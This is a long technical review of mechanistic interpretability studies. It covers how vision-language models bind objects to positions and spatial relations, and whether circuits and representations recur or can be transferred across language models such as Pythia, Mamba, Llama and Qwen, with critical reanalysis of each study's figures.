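Another result conflicts with the proposed explanation. If Pixtral's backbone always builds the order on the objects' own tokens, exchanging only the squares in layers 8 to 17 should change the answer even when the encoder's information is intact. The exchange reportedly did not change the answer. Either the encoder contributes more than proposed, or the backbone also writes order information onto the background.

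Pixtral may therefore use a different algorithm, but the evidence is fairly weak. Repeating the patching with the two-option questions, which Pixtral answers well, and with strips four tokens wide would provide more usable pairs and make the test more like the one for Qwen2-VL. If the exchange still had no effect before layer 8, the case for a different algorithm would be much stronger.

### What an object's own tokens contain

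Information about the order of the squares was spread over the background, but information about an object's identity seems to be more local. Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) studied this in LLaVA-1.5 with COCO photographs in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*. They chose objects that covered about 2 to 4% of the image. To make sure the model wasn't guessing from the context, they kept only photographs in which it recognised the object normally but not when the object was masked with noise.

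They then replaced groups of visual tokens with an average vector. The table shows the share of correct identifications the model lost when describing the photograph, saying whether the object was present, or answering an open question such as "What is on the bed?"

| Tokens replaced | Average number | Description | Yes or no | Open question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 13 | 33% | 15% | 33% |
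| Object and a border of one token | 33 | 72% | 51% | 87% |
| Tokens with the most influence on the answer | 40 | 49% | 36% | 50% |
| Random tokens | 40 | 2% | 0% | 0% |

Replacing the object and its immediate surroundings did more damage than replacing a larger number of tokens that an attribution method had scored as influential. But the sample may be small. The percentages for the object's tokens in the first two tests are all multiples of 1/39, which suggests about 39 photographs rather than the full dataset of 4,318. The results for LLaVA-Phi, a related model with a different language backbone, don't have this pattern and are even clearer, with replacement of the object and its border removing 83 to 96% of the model's correct identifications.

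Neo and colleagues also used the logit lens, which converts an intermediate vector into a word as the model's last layer would. In LLaVA-1.5's best layer, an average of 23.7% of an object's tokens decoded to the object's name, compared with 6.5% in Qwen2-VL-2B. The best layer was late in both models, on average around layer 26 of 33 in LLaVA and 25 of 29 in Qwen2-VL, counting the input as a layer.

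Neo and colleagues take this as a sign that the pattern is general, but the effect is nearly four times weaker in Qwen2-VL. Part of the gap may come from the measure, because a correct name in another language presumably counted as a miss. Some of LLaVA's tokens decoded to Chinese or Korean words, and this could happen more often in Qwen2-VL, whose developer is Chinese.

### Removing objects from LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL

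*Grounding Isn't Knowing* (2026) tests whether a model needs an object's own tokens to judge its spatial relation to another object. The researchers used 614 staged photographs from What'sUp, each with a target object and a reference object. They asked the models to draw a box around each object and choose the correct relation from four options. The table shows the results of replacing the reference object's tokens with an average vector.

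| Model | Reference boxes correct | After removal | Relations correct | After removal | After removal with a border of one token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 14.8% | 7.1% | 24.8% | 24.6% | 24.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 39.0% | 2.3% | 40.2% | 39.4% | 36.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.6% | 25.6% | 96.1% | 95.8% | 92.8% |

The scores for boxes average the success rates under three standards of precision. In all three models, removing an object made it much harder to locate but had little effect on accuracy about relations. The paper concludes that spatial reasoning does not require precise localisation.

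For LLaVA-1.5-7B, however, the result shows very little, because the model already did no measurably better than guessing among four options, which would be right 25% of the time. LLaVA-1.5-13B was 15 points above chance. Removing the tokens for the reference object and its border lowered its accuracy by 3.9 points, about a quarter of that margin, while removing the same number of random tokens lowered it by 1.2 points. Qwen2.5-VL-7B dropped by a similar 3.3 points, but it had started 71 points above chance.

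The informative result is therefore the one for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Removing the target object lowered the model's accuracy from 96.1% to 94.8%, and removing a border around the object as well lowered it to 89.7%. This fits the experiments with coloured squares, in which the squares' tokens did not reliably determine the answer. The information about relations may be in the surrounding background, which would explain why removing the border lowers accuracy further.

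There are two simpler explanations, however. A patch of identical average vectors may itself reveal where the object used to be. The other object's position may also reveal it, because if the visible object is on the left of the photograph, the missing one is probably on the right. Placing patches of average vectors elsewhere in the image as decoys would test the first explanation, and removing both objects at once could rule out the second.

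Another experiment provides some evidence for the first explanation. The researchers left the object's tokens in place but blocked all later tokens from attending to them in every layer. This harmed answers about relations considerably more than replacing the tokens with an average vector had. Blocking attention also hides the object's position, whereas an average vector still occupies that position in the sequence. The backbone may therefore need the object's position but not much information about its appearance.

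### Layers and heads in the two model families

The layer at which spatial information becomes readable differs between models. Linear probes read the position of visual tokens best around layer 14 in LLaVA-1.5-7B, layer 12 in LLaVA-1.5-13B and layer 10 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. With the logit lens, the correct relation became readable at the last prompt token of Qwen2.5-VL-7B only after layer 19. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the logit lens never recovered the relation clearly above chance. LLaVA evidently represents where things are in the image but doesn't turn this into correct answers about relations.

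To find the attention heads involved, the researchers used up to 50 photographs per model and edited the target object out of each one with inpainting. They moved one head's output at a time from the original photograph into the run on the edited one, and measured how much of the lost performance came back:

restored share = (L_edited − L_patched) / (L_edited − L_original)

The attention heads with the greatest effect on relations were in layers 16 to 20 of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, the strongest heads for both relations and boxes were earlier, in layers 11 to 16, even though that model has more layers.

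Few heads mattered for both tasks. The two tasks' lists of the ten most important heads shared two heads in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, two in LLaVA-1.5-7B and three in LLaVA-1.5-13B. Qwen2.5-VL-7B has 784 heads, so two random lists of ten would share about 0.13 heads on average, and an overlap of two is unlikely to be chance. But the model's two top-50 lists shared only three heads, and random lists of that length would share about 3.2. The overlap therefore seems limited to a few of the most important heads.

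The tasks may still depend on each other more than these lists suggest. Switching off the heads that mattered most for drawing boxes also sharply reduced accuracy on relations. Both model families show the same general pattern, with a few heads shared across tasks and many specialised ones. But the evidence is weaker for LLaVA-1.5-7B, because researchers can't learn much about how a model judges relations if it usually gets them wrong.

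### Why LLaVA and LLaMA fail

Two models may also carry out the same steps but fail at different ones. Kang and colleagues used spatial IDs to look for the step that fails in LLaVA-1.5-7B and LLaMA-3.2-Vision-11B, the two models in their study that made the most errors on COCO-spatial.

They first read each object's column from the vector at its name, by projecting the vector onto the axes they had found with rendered objects. They then compared the horizontal gap between the two objects in the model with the gap in the photograph:

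deviation = (c_A − c_B in the model) − (c_A − c_B in the photograph)

Suppose a dog is in column 3 and a cat in column 1, so the true gap is 2. If the model places the dog at 1.5 and the cat at 2, its gap is −0.5, which deviates from the true gap by −2.5. In both models, the deviation tended to be more negative when the answer was wrong. Kang and colleagues conclude that the location was already wrong at the object names and that the later layers accurately used this wrong location.

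They then blurred either the object or other parts of the photograph. Compared with blurring the object, blurring other parts tended to matter more when LLaVA answered wrongly than when it answered correctly. The researchers take this as a sign that LLaVA's encoder had failed to detect the object. They found no such difference in LLaMA, and suggest that its encoder recognises the objects but the step from image to text goes wrong.

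This distinction is plausible but not well established. Blurring changes the input to the whole model, so LLaVA's result could also occur if the encoder represents the object correctly but the backbone attends to the wrong region. For LLaMA, finding no difference is only weak evidence that the encoder works well.

The researchers also added the correct spatial IDs to the object names, using rendered images. In LLaVA, this raised accuracy by 13.4% at layer 1 but had little effect in the middle and later layers. That is surprising because LLaVA's spatial IDs are clearest around layer 12, so if wrong locations at the object names caused the errors, correcting them there should have helped. In LLaMA, adding the correct IDs in the middle layers raised accuracy by only about 1%, although the model made fewer errors on these images to begin with. Kang and colleagues call their diagnosis preliminary,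 and these results are a good reason to be cautious about it.

### Training can change the algorithm

A model's training can also change how it binds things, even if its architecture stays the same. Buzeta and colleagues showed this with a small 12-layer transformer. It received a list such as "red circle, green triangle", then a second list that assigned an item to each shape, and had to name the item that went with a colour. After training on lists of up to eight objects, it was always right on lists of that length or shorter, but only 37.2% of the time on longer ones.

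The researchers then continued training the same model with images of the shapes in place of the first list. A separate, frozen encoder converted the images into tokens. Finally, they trained the model on a mixture of 80% text and 20% images. Its accuracy on longer text lists rose to 69.5%, although no training example contained more than eight objects.

Interchange interventions suggested why. The researchers built pairs of inputs for which looking up an object by its position in the list and by its content would give different answers. The model trained only on text relied almost entirely on position. It located red in, say, the second pair, then retrieved the item from that pair. After training on images, it mostly matched colours and shapes by their content, which works for a list of any length. The researchers suggest that training on images makes the model rely less on position because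 a red circle can appear anywhere in an image.

Images also consist of many tokens, so the model had trained on longer sequences. To check whether this alone explained the gain, the researchers trained the text-only model with meaningless tokens between the pairs. This raised accuracy on longer lists to 57.5%, so longer sequences can explain a good part of the gain but probably not all of it. The intervention results support this, because the model trained with meaningless tokens still relied mostly on position.

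The algorithm also varied among the models trained on images. Some used colour as the key for finding the item, and others used shape. The choice depended on the image encoder and the model's random initialisation, so two models with the same architecture can learn different algorithms for the same task.

Buzeta and colleagues found a similar but smaller shift in released models. The table gives the ratio of content-based to position-based retrieval on text tasks at the layer where interventions had the largest effect.

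| Generation | Layer | Language model | VLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2 | 22 | 1.38 | 1.50 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 22 | 1.22 | 1.28 |
| Qwen 3 | 28 | 1.82 | 2.46 |

The later conference version by Buzeta and colleagues reports a similar shift in a fourth family, InternLM 3. In the Qwen models, the layer stayed the same while the mix of algorithms changed. If we count only these two kinds of retrieval, the share based on content rose from 58% in the language model to 60% in the VLM for Qwen 2, from 55% to 56% for Qwen 2.5, and from 65% to 71% for Qwen 3. Most of these changes are small, and the VLMs may also have had more training on text. The ratio between the two kinds differed about as much between the Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 language models as between Qwen 3 and its VLM, so training on images is only one of several things that affect it.

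These results are compatible with the position IDs that Assouel and colleagues found in VLMs, because the two studies concern different kinds of position. Training on images can make a model rely less on an object's place in a text list, while the model still uses the object's place in an image to find its colour.

### Moved mechanisms and changed algorithms

Many differences between VLMs concern where in the network a step takes place. Cui, Prakash and colleagues found that an object's place in the row reached the last prompt token in layers 18 to 21 of 28 in Qwen2-VL-2B and layers 22 to 25 of 36 in Qwen3-VL-8B, roughly 60 to 75% of the way through the backbone in both models. Position codes and extra entry points for visual features also seem to change when order becomes readable or where an exchange takes effect, but the model can still take the same steps.

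The best evidence that a model's algorithm can change comes from an experiment that varied the training and kept the architecture fixed. Pixtral's mechanism may differ from that of the Qwen models because of its architecture, but its training data and developer are also different. Researchers could separate these causes by training several VLMs with the same backbone and data, changing only the position code or the number of entry points, and repeating each design with different random seeds. If the patching results differed more between designs than between seeds, the design would be the likely cause.

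## Which findings recur across language models

Researchers have compared mechanisms across more kinds of language models than VLMs, including language models without attention heads. This evidence all comes from text, so it applies to images only by analogy. The analogy is most reasonable for steps in a VLM's backbone, which is itself a language model, and doesn't extend to the vision encoder. Text may be a poor guide to images even within a single VLM. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (Shao, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that multimodal models can use structurally different circuits for the same task.

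### Matching features between Pythia and Mamba

Wang and colleagues compared a Pythia model with 160 million parameters and a Mamba model with 130 million. Both had learned from the same collection of text and split it into tokens in the same way, so the main difference was the architecture. Mamba is a state-space model. In place of attention, each layer blends a token with the few tokens just before it, a step called local convolution, and then updates a running state:

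h(t) = F_a(c(t)) ∘ h(t−1) + F_b(c(t))

Here c(t) is the blend at position t, and ∘ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The first term determines how much of the old state the model keeps, and the second determines what it adds.

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, and Pythia's neurons have no clear counterpart in Mamba. The researchers therefore trained sparse autoencoders, small networks that express a vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. Training favours accurate reconstruction but penalises active features, so most features are inactive on any given token. The vectors in both models had 768 entries, and each layer's dictionary had 24,576 features.

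They ran both models on a million tokens of web text and, for each Pythia feature, found the Mamba feature whose activity correlated with it most strongly. For comparison, they matched Pythia with a second Pythia trained with a different random seed, and matched two sets of autoencoders for the same Pythia.

| Comparison | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Features of Pythia and Mamba | 0.74 |
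| Features of two Pythias with different seeds | 0.76 |
| Features from two sets of autoencoders for one Pythia | 0.81 |
| Neurons of Pythia and Mamba | Close to 0 |

Changing the architecture lowered the average by only 0.02 more than changing the seed did. The researchers got similar results with RWKV, a third architecture.

But the 0.02 probably understates the difference. Mamba has twice as many layers, so each Pythia feature had about 590,000 possible matches in Mamba and only 295,000 in the second Pythia. A larger pool tends to contain a closer match even if the models are no more alike.

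The best matches were also mostly simple features, such as one that responds to a single punctuation mark. Any model that processes the same tokens has to represent the current token, so these matches are weak evidence of a shared mechanism. More complex features usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. A correlation shows only that two features respond to the same text, not that later layers use them the same way.

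### The induction circuit in both architectures

The induction circuit provides better evidence about how the models use what they represent. If a text mentions "Mia Lopez" and later mentions "Mia" again, an induction circuit predicts "Lopez". In a transformer, one attention head copies information about the first "Mia" to the position of "Lopez". At the second "Mia", another head uses that information to find "Lopez" and copies it.

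Wang and colleagues looked for the equivalent in Mamba using path patching, a kind of activation patching in which the replaced vector can affect the output only along chosen routes. They took the running state just before the second "Mia" and replaced it with the state from a text with a different surname. This lowered the logit for "Lopez" by 8 to 10 points at layer 17 and by 0.7 to 2 points at layer 20. Layer 12 had an effect of about 2 points when the two mentions were 64 or 128 tokens apart, more than layer 20 at those distances, although they describe layers other than 17 and 20 as mostly irrelevant. Mamba may therefore rely on an extra step for distant repetitions.

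The researchers then traced where layer 17 gets its information. The local convolution combines "Mia" and "Lopez" at the token after "Lopez", and the pair enters the running state there. Replacing either word's contribution to the convolution lowered the logit by about 8 to 15 points. So both models link neighbouring tokens, store the link and use it when the first token appears again, but Mamba does this without attention heads. The researchers also saw Mamba's one-position delay in a second task and don't know why it arises.

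This is good evidence that an algorithm can recur in a very different architecture, although the researchers compared the two circuits by inspection and did not calculate their similarity. The evidence also comes from small models and a task closely tied to predicting the next word. Judging whether a cup is to the left of a plate is less directly useful for predicting the next word, so models may be less likely to converge on the same method.

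### Five kinds of correspondence

Circuits in Pythia and Mamba can be "the same" in different respects. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) distinguishes five kinds of correspondence.

| Correspondence | What researchers would find in both models |
|---|---|
| Functional | Components that do the same job |
| Positional | Components in the same layer, or at the same relative depth |
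| Developmental | Components that appear at a similar point in training |
| Relational | Components that interact with others in the same way |
| Configurational | Components that occupy a similar region of the space of weights or activations |

Trott thinks functional correspondence is the only kind strictly necessary for saying that two circuits do the same thing. The other kinds can make the claim more convincing, and they help researchers predict where or when to look for a circuit in a new model.

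To see how the kinds can come apart, Trott studied heads that attend to the previous token, which induction circuits in transformers need. The study covered Pythia models with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters and nine random seeds of each size, or 36 models in all. At 16 points in training, Trott ran the models on ten English stories and gave every head h a score:

R(h) = (1/(n−1)) · Σ A(i, i−1), summed over i = 2 to n

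Here n is the number of tokens in a sentence, and A(i, i−1) is the share of attention that the head at token i gives to the token before it. A head that always attended only to the previous token would score 1.

In models of every size, the highest-scoring head began to stand out at about the same point, after roughly 1,000 training steps, or about two billion of the 300 billion training tokens. The curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of the same size and 0.95 between different sizes. Larger models developed such heads slightly earlier and reached higher scores.

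These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem. If every curve starts low, rises and then levels off, any two will correlate strongly even if one rises somewhat later. Most of the 16 measurements also came from the first 1,000 of 143,000 steps, so the study could easily miss later differences in timing. Larger models may score higher partly because they have more heads, since the measure uses only the best head in each model.

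The heads' positions varied considerably more. In the smallest model, the head with the highest score was in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others. Across sizes, previous-token attention tended to peak in the middle layers, but not reliably enough for a researcher to know where to look. Trott measured only where the heads attend, not what they contribute to the model's predictions, so the study doesn't establish that the heads serve the same function in different models.

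The variation between seeds matters for comparisons of VLMs. In the experiments on spatial relations, the most important heads were in later layers in Qwen2.5-VL-7B than in LLaVA-1.5-13B. The architecture may explain this, but two training runs of the same model might also differ. Developers rarely release several seeds of a VLM, so researchers usually can't check. Developmental correspondence is hard to use for a similar reason, because it requires copies of a model from different stages of training, which developers also rarely release.

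### Are similar representations a sign of similar mechanisms?

Tracing a circuit in dozens of models takes a lot of work, so researchers often compare representations as a whole. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared those of 14 language models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and added two larger models to check the effect of scale. They gave the models 800 problems, 200 each from tests of mathematics, science, common misconceptions and everyday knowledge, and recorded the vectors at the last token of each problem.

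The models' vectors have different lengths, so one can't compare them entry by entry. Usama and Chang used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two models arrange the same set of problems:

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

Each row of X is one model's vector for a problem, and the same row of Y is the other model's vector for that problem. Each set of vectors has had its average subtracted, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA is 1 if the two sets are the same apart from rotation and overall scale.

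If each vector has only one entry, CKA is the squared correlation. Suppose one model represents four problems as −1, −1, 1 and 1, and another represents them as 1, 1, −1 and −1. CKA is 1, because both models give the first two problems one value and the last two another. If the second model uses −1, 1, −1 and 1 instead, CKA is 0.

The researchers divided each model at the first layer where a probe could predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. Averaged over all 91 pairs of models, CKA was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. They conclude that findings about early circuits, such as induction heads, should generalise across architectures, but findings about reasoning circuits in late layers are unlikely to.

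The researchers' own control seriously weakens the first half of this conclusion. Models with random weights had an average CKA of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for the trained models. The researchers didn't divide the untrained models into two stages, so these averages are not strictly comparable with 0.875. But two untrained models, which have no induction circuit, can evidently have a CKA almost as high as the early layers of two trained models, so a high CKA is little reason to expect a learned circuit to transfer.

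Usama and Chang trained a probe on one model to predict whether that model would answer correctly, then used it to predict whether a second model would. It was right 66% of the time, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. When they removed the corresponding directions from the models' vectors, 1.5% of answers changed on the five problems that all 14 models solved, and 5.5% changed on a broader selection. The researchers take these results as evidence that models share information about correctness without using it.

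The experiment doesn't show that shared features are generally unused. Information about correctness is an unusual case, since a model can solve a problem without using an estimate of its own chances of success. But if representations can share information that plays little part in producing the answer, researchers can't infer a shared circuit from shared representations. CKA was even slightly higher when two models gave different answers (0.951) than when they gave the same one (0.906).

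The claim about late layers is doubtful too. A low CKA shows that two models arrange the problems differently, but the models could still carry out the same steps with different vectors. The size of the drop is also uncertain, because a separate measurement in the same paper gives a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers, and the researchers don't explain why this differs from 0.274.

There is better evidence for a difference between early and late layers. Usama and Chang cite stitching experiments, in which researchers join the first part of one network to the last part of another. Stitching tends to work in early or middle layers and to fail in late ones. Unlike CKA, it tests whether one network can use the other's vectors, but it doesn't test whether the two share an algorithm.

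The patching results from VLMs fit the proposed boundary poorly. The five VLMs that Cui, Prakash and colleagues studied shared the late steps and differed more in the earlier step that supplies the order. Researchers could test the boundary directly in language models by patching one early and one late circuit in many models and comparing how often each recurs.

### Heads that share keys

Findings might also fail to transfer because attention designs differ between models, according to Usama and Chang. In the original design, multi-head attention, every head computes its own queries, keys and values. In grouped-query attention, which saves memory, several heads have separate queries but share keys and values. *Hallucinated Span Detection with Multi-View Attention Features* (2025) describes two models that use grouped-query attention. Llama-3-8B has 32 heads per layer but only 8 sets of keys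 and values, so four heads share each set. In Qwen2.5-7B, seven heads share each of 4 sets.

Assouel and colleagues changed which object the model looked up by swapping part of the keys of two objects. If a model's attention heads share keys, such a swap affects every head that uses them, so researchers can't attribute the result to a single head.

Usama and Chang set the output of one attention head at a time to zero, at three depths in each of six models, and counted how many of 30 correct answers changed. The table shows the result for the most influential head in each model and the paper's label for the type of attention.

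| Model | Label in the paper | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Separate keys | 63.3% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | Separate keys | 46.7% |
| Gemma-1-2B | Separate keys | 43.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | Separate keys | 43.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Shared keys | 20.0% |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | Shared keys | 20.0% |

The researchers conclude that the two designs distribute computation differently, and that findings from models with separate keys may not transfer to those with shared keys. However, at least three of the labels are wrong. According to *Gemma* (2024), the developer's report on the first Gemma models, all eight heads in a layer of the 2B model share a single set of keys and values. The small Qwen2.5 models use grouped-query attention, as the 7B model does. SmolLM2 is therefore the only model in the table that could have separate keys.

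With the labels corrected, the effect in models with shared keys ranges from 20% to 63.3%, and SmolLM2 falls within that range. Effects also don't weaken as more heads share keys. *Gemma 2* (2024) describes two heads sharing each set of keys, yet the most influential head mattered less than half as much in Gemma-2-2B as in Gemma-1-2B, where eight heads share one set. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that shared keys change how much a single head matters. Models do seem to differ for some other reason, though the smallest effect, 20% of 30 problems, is only six answers.

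### Comparing circuits directly

*Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) extracts circuits for the same task from GPT-2, Pythia and Llama, matches their features by how strongly their activity correlates, and compares the connections. It measures the overlap with Jaccard similarity, as *Counting Circuits* did, but counts shared connections instead of shared heads.

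Circuit similarity between model families was 0.68 to 0.73 for modular arithmetic, 0.49 to 0.61 for factual questions and 0.38 to 0.52 for a third task, listed as "Wino." Between Llama models with 7 and 70 billion parameters, it was higher on all three tasks, at 0.82, 0.74 and 0.67. Models from one family share much of their design and training, so we would expect their circuits to be more alike.

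The high values for arithmetic fit a result from Usama and Chang. Across all 800 problems, models were more similar on hard problems than on easy ones, but in mathematics they were more similar on easy ones (0.89 compared with 0.76). The researchers suggest that arithmetic allows only a few correct methods, so models that succeed must use similar ones, though they acknowledge that they proposed this explanation after seeing the result. If it is right, mechanisms for counting or left–right order might recur more widely than mechanisms for open-ended questions about a scene.

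Shao and colleagues note that a circuit with more overlap isn't always better at reproducing a model's behaviour, so they tested whether a circuit from a small model can predict a working circuit in a larger one.

### Predicting a larger model's circuit

Their method carries importance scores from one model to the other. It doesn't carry the models' vectors, which require a different kind of learned map. Each attention head and each MLP in the small model gets a score for how much it matters to a task. Llama-3 1B has 528 such components and Llama-3 3B has 700. A matrix W converts the scores s of the small model into predicted scores for the large one:

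ŝ = sW

The researchers train W by intervening on the large model. They run it on a normal prompt and on a corrupted one in which the information needed for the answer is different. For example, the prompt might be "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a bottle of milk to", and the corrupted version might use other names. They then set the output of each component j to a mixture of the two runs:

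a(j) = m(j) · a_normal(j) + (1 − m(j)) · a_corrupted(j)

Here m(j) is the predicted score, squeezed between 0 and 1. Training adjusts W so that the model's predictions stay close to those for the normal prompt while the average of m stays small. W therefore has to give high scores to a limited set of components that can preserve the behaviour.

To evaluate a prediction, the researchers keep only the highest-scoring components and measure how much of the model's performance these restore. They repeat this for sets of different sizes and calculate the area under the resulting curve. An untrained W scores 0.25. The area would also be 0.25 if keeping half the components restored no performance, keeping all of them restored full performance, and a straight line joined these two points. A score of 0.25 therefore probably means that the method found no useful circuit.

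The table shows the results for Llama-3 1B and 3B. For the carried circuits, the researchers trained W on the other five tasks. As a control, they scrambled the small model's scores before applying W.

| Task | Direct search in the 3B model | Carried from the 1B model | Carried, scores scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the object | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Multiple choice | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
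| Addition | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Subtraction | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| Science questions, easy | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| Science questions, hard | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.25 |

The carried circuits did better than the controls on all six tasks. The multiple-choice result is the most convincing, because the carried circuit matched the direct search and scrambling removed nearly all the gain. But on the easy science questions, scrambled scores did almost as well as real ones, so W had mostly learned which components of the large model are generally useful.

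For addition and subtraction, carried circuits did much better than direct search, but only because direct search found almost nothing. The two tasks are also closely related, and the researchers trained W on one before testing the other. The results are therefore weaker evidence for transfer to an unfamiliar task than they appear.

Shao and colleagues also tried a fixed W that matched components only by relative depth, and it scored 0.25 on every task. A component's relative depth in the small model is evidently not enough to find its counterpart in the large one, which fits Trott's finding that positions vary.

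### Where circuit transfer fails

Results were worse for larger gaps in size and for Qwen-2.5. The next table shows results on the multiple-choice task for the best carried circuit in each pair. The paper calculates recovery as the carried score divided by the direct score. Since an untrained W already scores at least 0.25, the last column subtracts its score from both scores.

| Models | Carried | Direct | Recovery in the paper | Recovery above untrained W |
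|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, 1B to 3B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 103% | 105% |
| Llama-3, 1B to 8B | 0.51 | 1.02 | 50% | 34% |
| Llama-3, 3B to 8B | 0.46 | 1.02 | 45% | 27% |
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5B to 1.5B | 0.30 | 1.07 | 28% | 6% |
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5B to 3B | 0.37 | 1.13 | 33% | 14% |
| Qwen-2.5, 1.5B to 3B | 0.33 | 1.13 | 29% | 6% |

The transferred circuits scored about the same in all three Llama pairs. Recovery fell because direct search, the baseline, worked much better in the 8B model than in the 3B model. Much of the apparent success with the smallest pair therefore comes from a weak baseline. In Qwen-2.5, very little transferred.

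The clearest failures were in GPT-2, on the task of naming who receives an object, even though researchers first described a circuit for this task in GPT-2 small. Direct search scored 1.42 in GPT-2 medium and 1.30 in GPT-2 large, where values above 1 mean that partial circuits outperformed the full model. Circuits transferred from GPT-2 small scored only 0.22 to 0.30, about the same as an untrained W.

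Shao and colleagues suggest that larger models may spread a computation over more components, or that the importance scores may be noisy. Noise probably doesn't explain the GPT-2 results, because direct search found strong circuits in both the medium and large models, yet transferring a circuit from one to the other also failed.

These failures don't show that the models use different mechanisms. Transferring a circuit from GPT-2 medium to GPT-2 large failed even when the researchers trained W on the same task. Success there wouldn't have required any real correspondence between the models, because the right matrix W can turn a single set of source scores, unless they are all zero, into any chosen target scores, including those of the circuit that direct search found. Training didn't find such a matrix, so the problem lies at least partly in the method. The same is true of Qwen-2.5, where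 training on the test task also left most scores near 0.3. A failure on a new task would be informative only for pairs of models in which the method first succeeds on the task used for training.

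## Carrying a vector from one model to another through a learned map

Shao and colleagues tried to predict which components of a larger model matter for a task. Other researchers try to translate vectors from one model to another. The two models use different coordinates, so researchers first need to learn how these correspond, which they can do by giving both models the same texts and comparing the resulting vectors.

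Armstrong and colleagues used learned maps to carry vectors between 11 language models from five families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. They tested all 110 ordered pairs, but none of the models was a vision-language model (VLM).

### Fitting the map

The researchers ran both models of a pair on 5,400 ordinary questions, 600 from each of nine domains. For each question, they recorded the residual stream at the last token, at the same relative depth in both models, and scaled it to length 1. The source model's vectors, minus their average, form the rows of a matrix X, and the target model's vectors form the rows of Y. Ridge regression then gives a matrix that predicts the target's vectors from the source's:

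W = (XᵀX + kI)⁻¹XᵀY

Here I is the identity matrix, and k is a penalty that keeps the entries of W small, so that the map doesn't fit noise. A direction d in the source becomes dW in the target. The map never uses labels, such as which answers are correct.

Armstrong and colleagues carried one direction that steers a model and two tools that only read information from it. One of these tools is a correctness direction. For 50 questions with known answers, they took the source model's vector for the correct answer, subtracted the average vector for the wrong answers, and averaged the results. To answer a new question, they chose the candidate whose vector lies furthest along this direction. As a baseline, they chose the candidate to which the model gives the highest average log probability per token. On ARC, a set of science questions, Gemma-2-9B's own direction raised its accuracy from 64%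 to 85%.

The other reading tool is a sentiment probe, the difference between the average vectors for 50 positive and 50 negative reviews.

The table shows how well the two reading tools worked after the researchers carried them to the target models. For correctness, it gives recovery, which is the share of the native direction's gain that the carried direction reproduces, with 95% intervals from resampling the models. TruthfulQA is a test of common misconceptions. For sentiment, it gives accuracy, and the target models' own probes reached 89.5%.

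| Data used to fit the map | ARC | TruthfulQA | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 16% (−23 to 46) | 77% (69 to 85) | 81.7% |
| General questions and task prompts | 88% (66 to 101) | 98% (97 to 100) | 89.6% |
| General questions and similar prompts from other datasets | 73% (41 to 93) | 82% (79 to 86) | 88.6% |
| School mathematics only | −66% (−95 to −34) | 15% (3 to 24) | 57.5% |
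| General questions, random source direction (control) | −149% (−185 to −116) | −3% (−13 to 5) | 47.5% |

The task prompts are unlabelled texts of the kind the tool is used on, either the candidate answers to 200 questions from each test or 256 reviews. Adding them made the tools carried over from another model nearly as good as the native ones.

### How much the general map carried

The 16% recovery on ARC understates how well the general map worked. The baseline was already right on about 57% of the questions, so a direction that reduced the model to random guessing among four answers would have a recovery of about −160%. This is why the random control scores so badly. If we measure from chance rather than from the baseline, the general map kept about two thirds of the native direction's advantage on ARC, 83% on TruthfulQA and 80% on sentiment. Adding task prompts raises the ARC figure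 to about 95%.

TruthfulQA is also an easier test than it seems. Guessing would give a recovery of about −36%, but random directions scored around −5%, so the correct answers must differ from the wrong ones in ways that even a random direction can partly detect. The researchers also tried the target's first principal component, the direction along which its vectors for the candidate answers vary most. This requires no labels or source model, yet it recovered 86% of the gain, more than the direction carried through the general map. On ARC, the first principal component failed, with a recovery of −14%, while the carried direction reached 88% with the same prompts. ARC is therefore better evidence that carrying a direction adds something. The carried direction was about as useful as 25 labelled questions in the target.

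Mapping the difference between two averages gives the same result as mapping the source's vectors for both sets of answers and then taking the difference between their averages. If the map predicts the target's vectors well, the result must resemble the difference researchers would find in the target itself. A successful transfer therefore shows that both models represent correct and wrong answers in linearly related ways. It doesn't show that they compute these representations by the same steps. It also doesn't show that either model uses the correctness direction when it answers, because the researchers never steered with it.

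### The coverage score

Armstrong and colleagues explain the effect of the task prompts with a coverage score, which measures how much of a direction survives the fitting procedure:

c = ‖dS‖ / ‖d‖, with S = (XᵀX + kI)⁻¹XᵀX

Suppose the two models correspond perfectly, so that Y = XA for some matrix A. The target's own direction is then dA, but the ridge map gives dSA. S shrinks every component of d, especially those along which the source's vectors vary less.

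For example, let d = (0.6, 0.8) and k = 1. Suppose the prompts vary only along the first axis, so that XᵀX is diagonal with entries 9 and 0. Then S is diagonal with entries 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9 and 0/(0 + 1) = 0, and it turns d into (0.54, 0). The coverage score is 0.54. The map has removed the larger component of d, and the result points 53 degrees away from d.

If the prompts vary equally along both axes, both diagonal entries of XᵀX are 9, d becomes (0.54, 0.72), and the score becomes 0.9. The vector is shorter than before but points the same way. The change in length does no harm because the researchers rescale carried directions.

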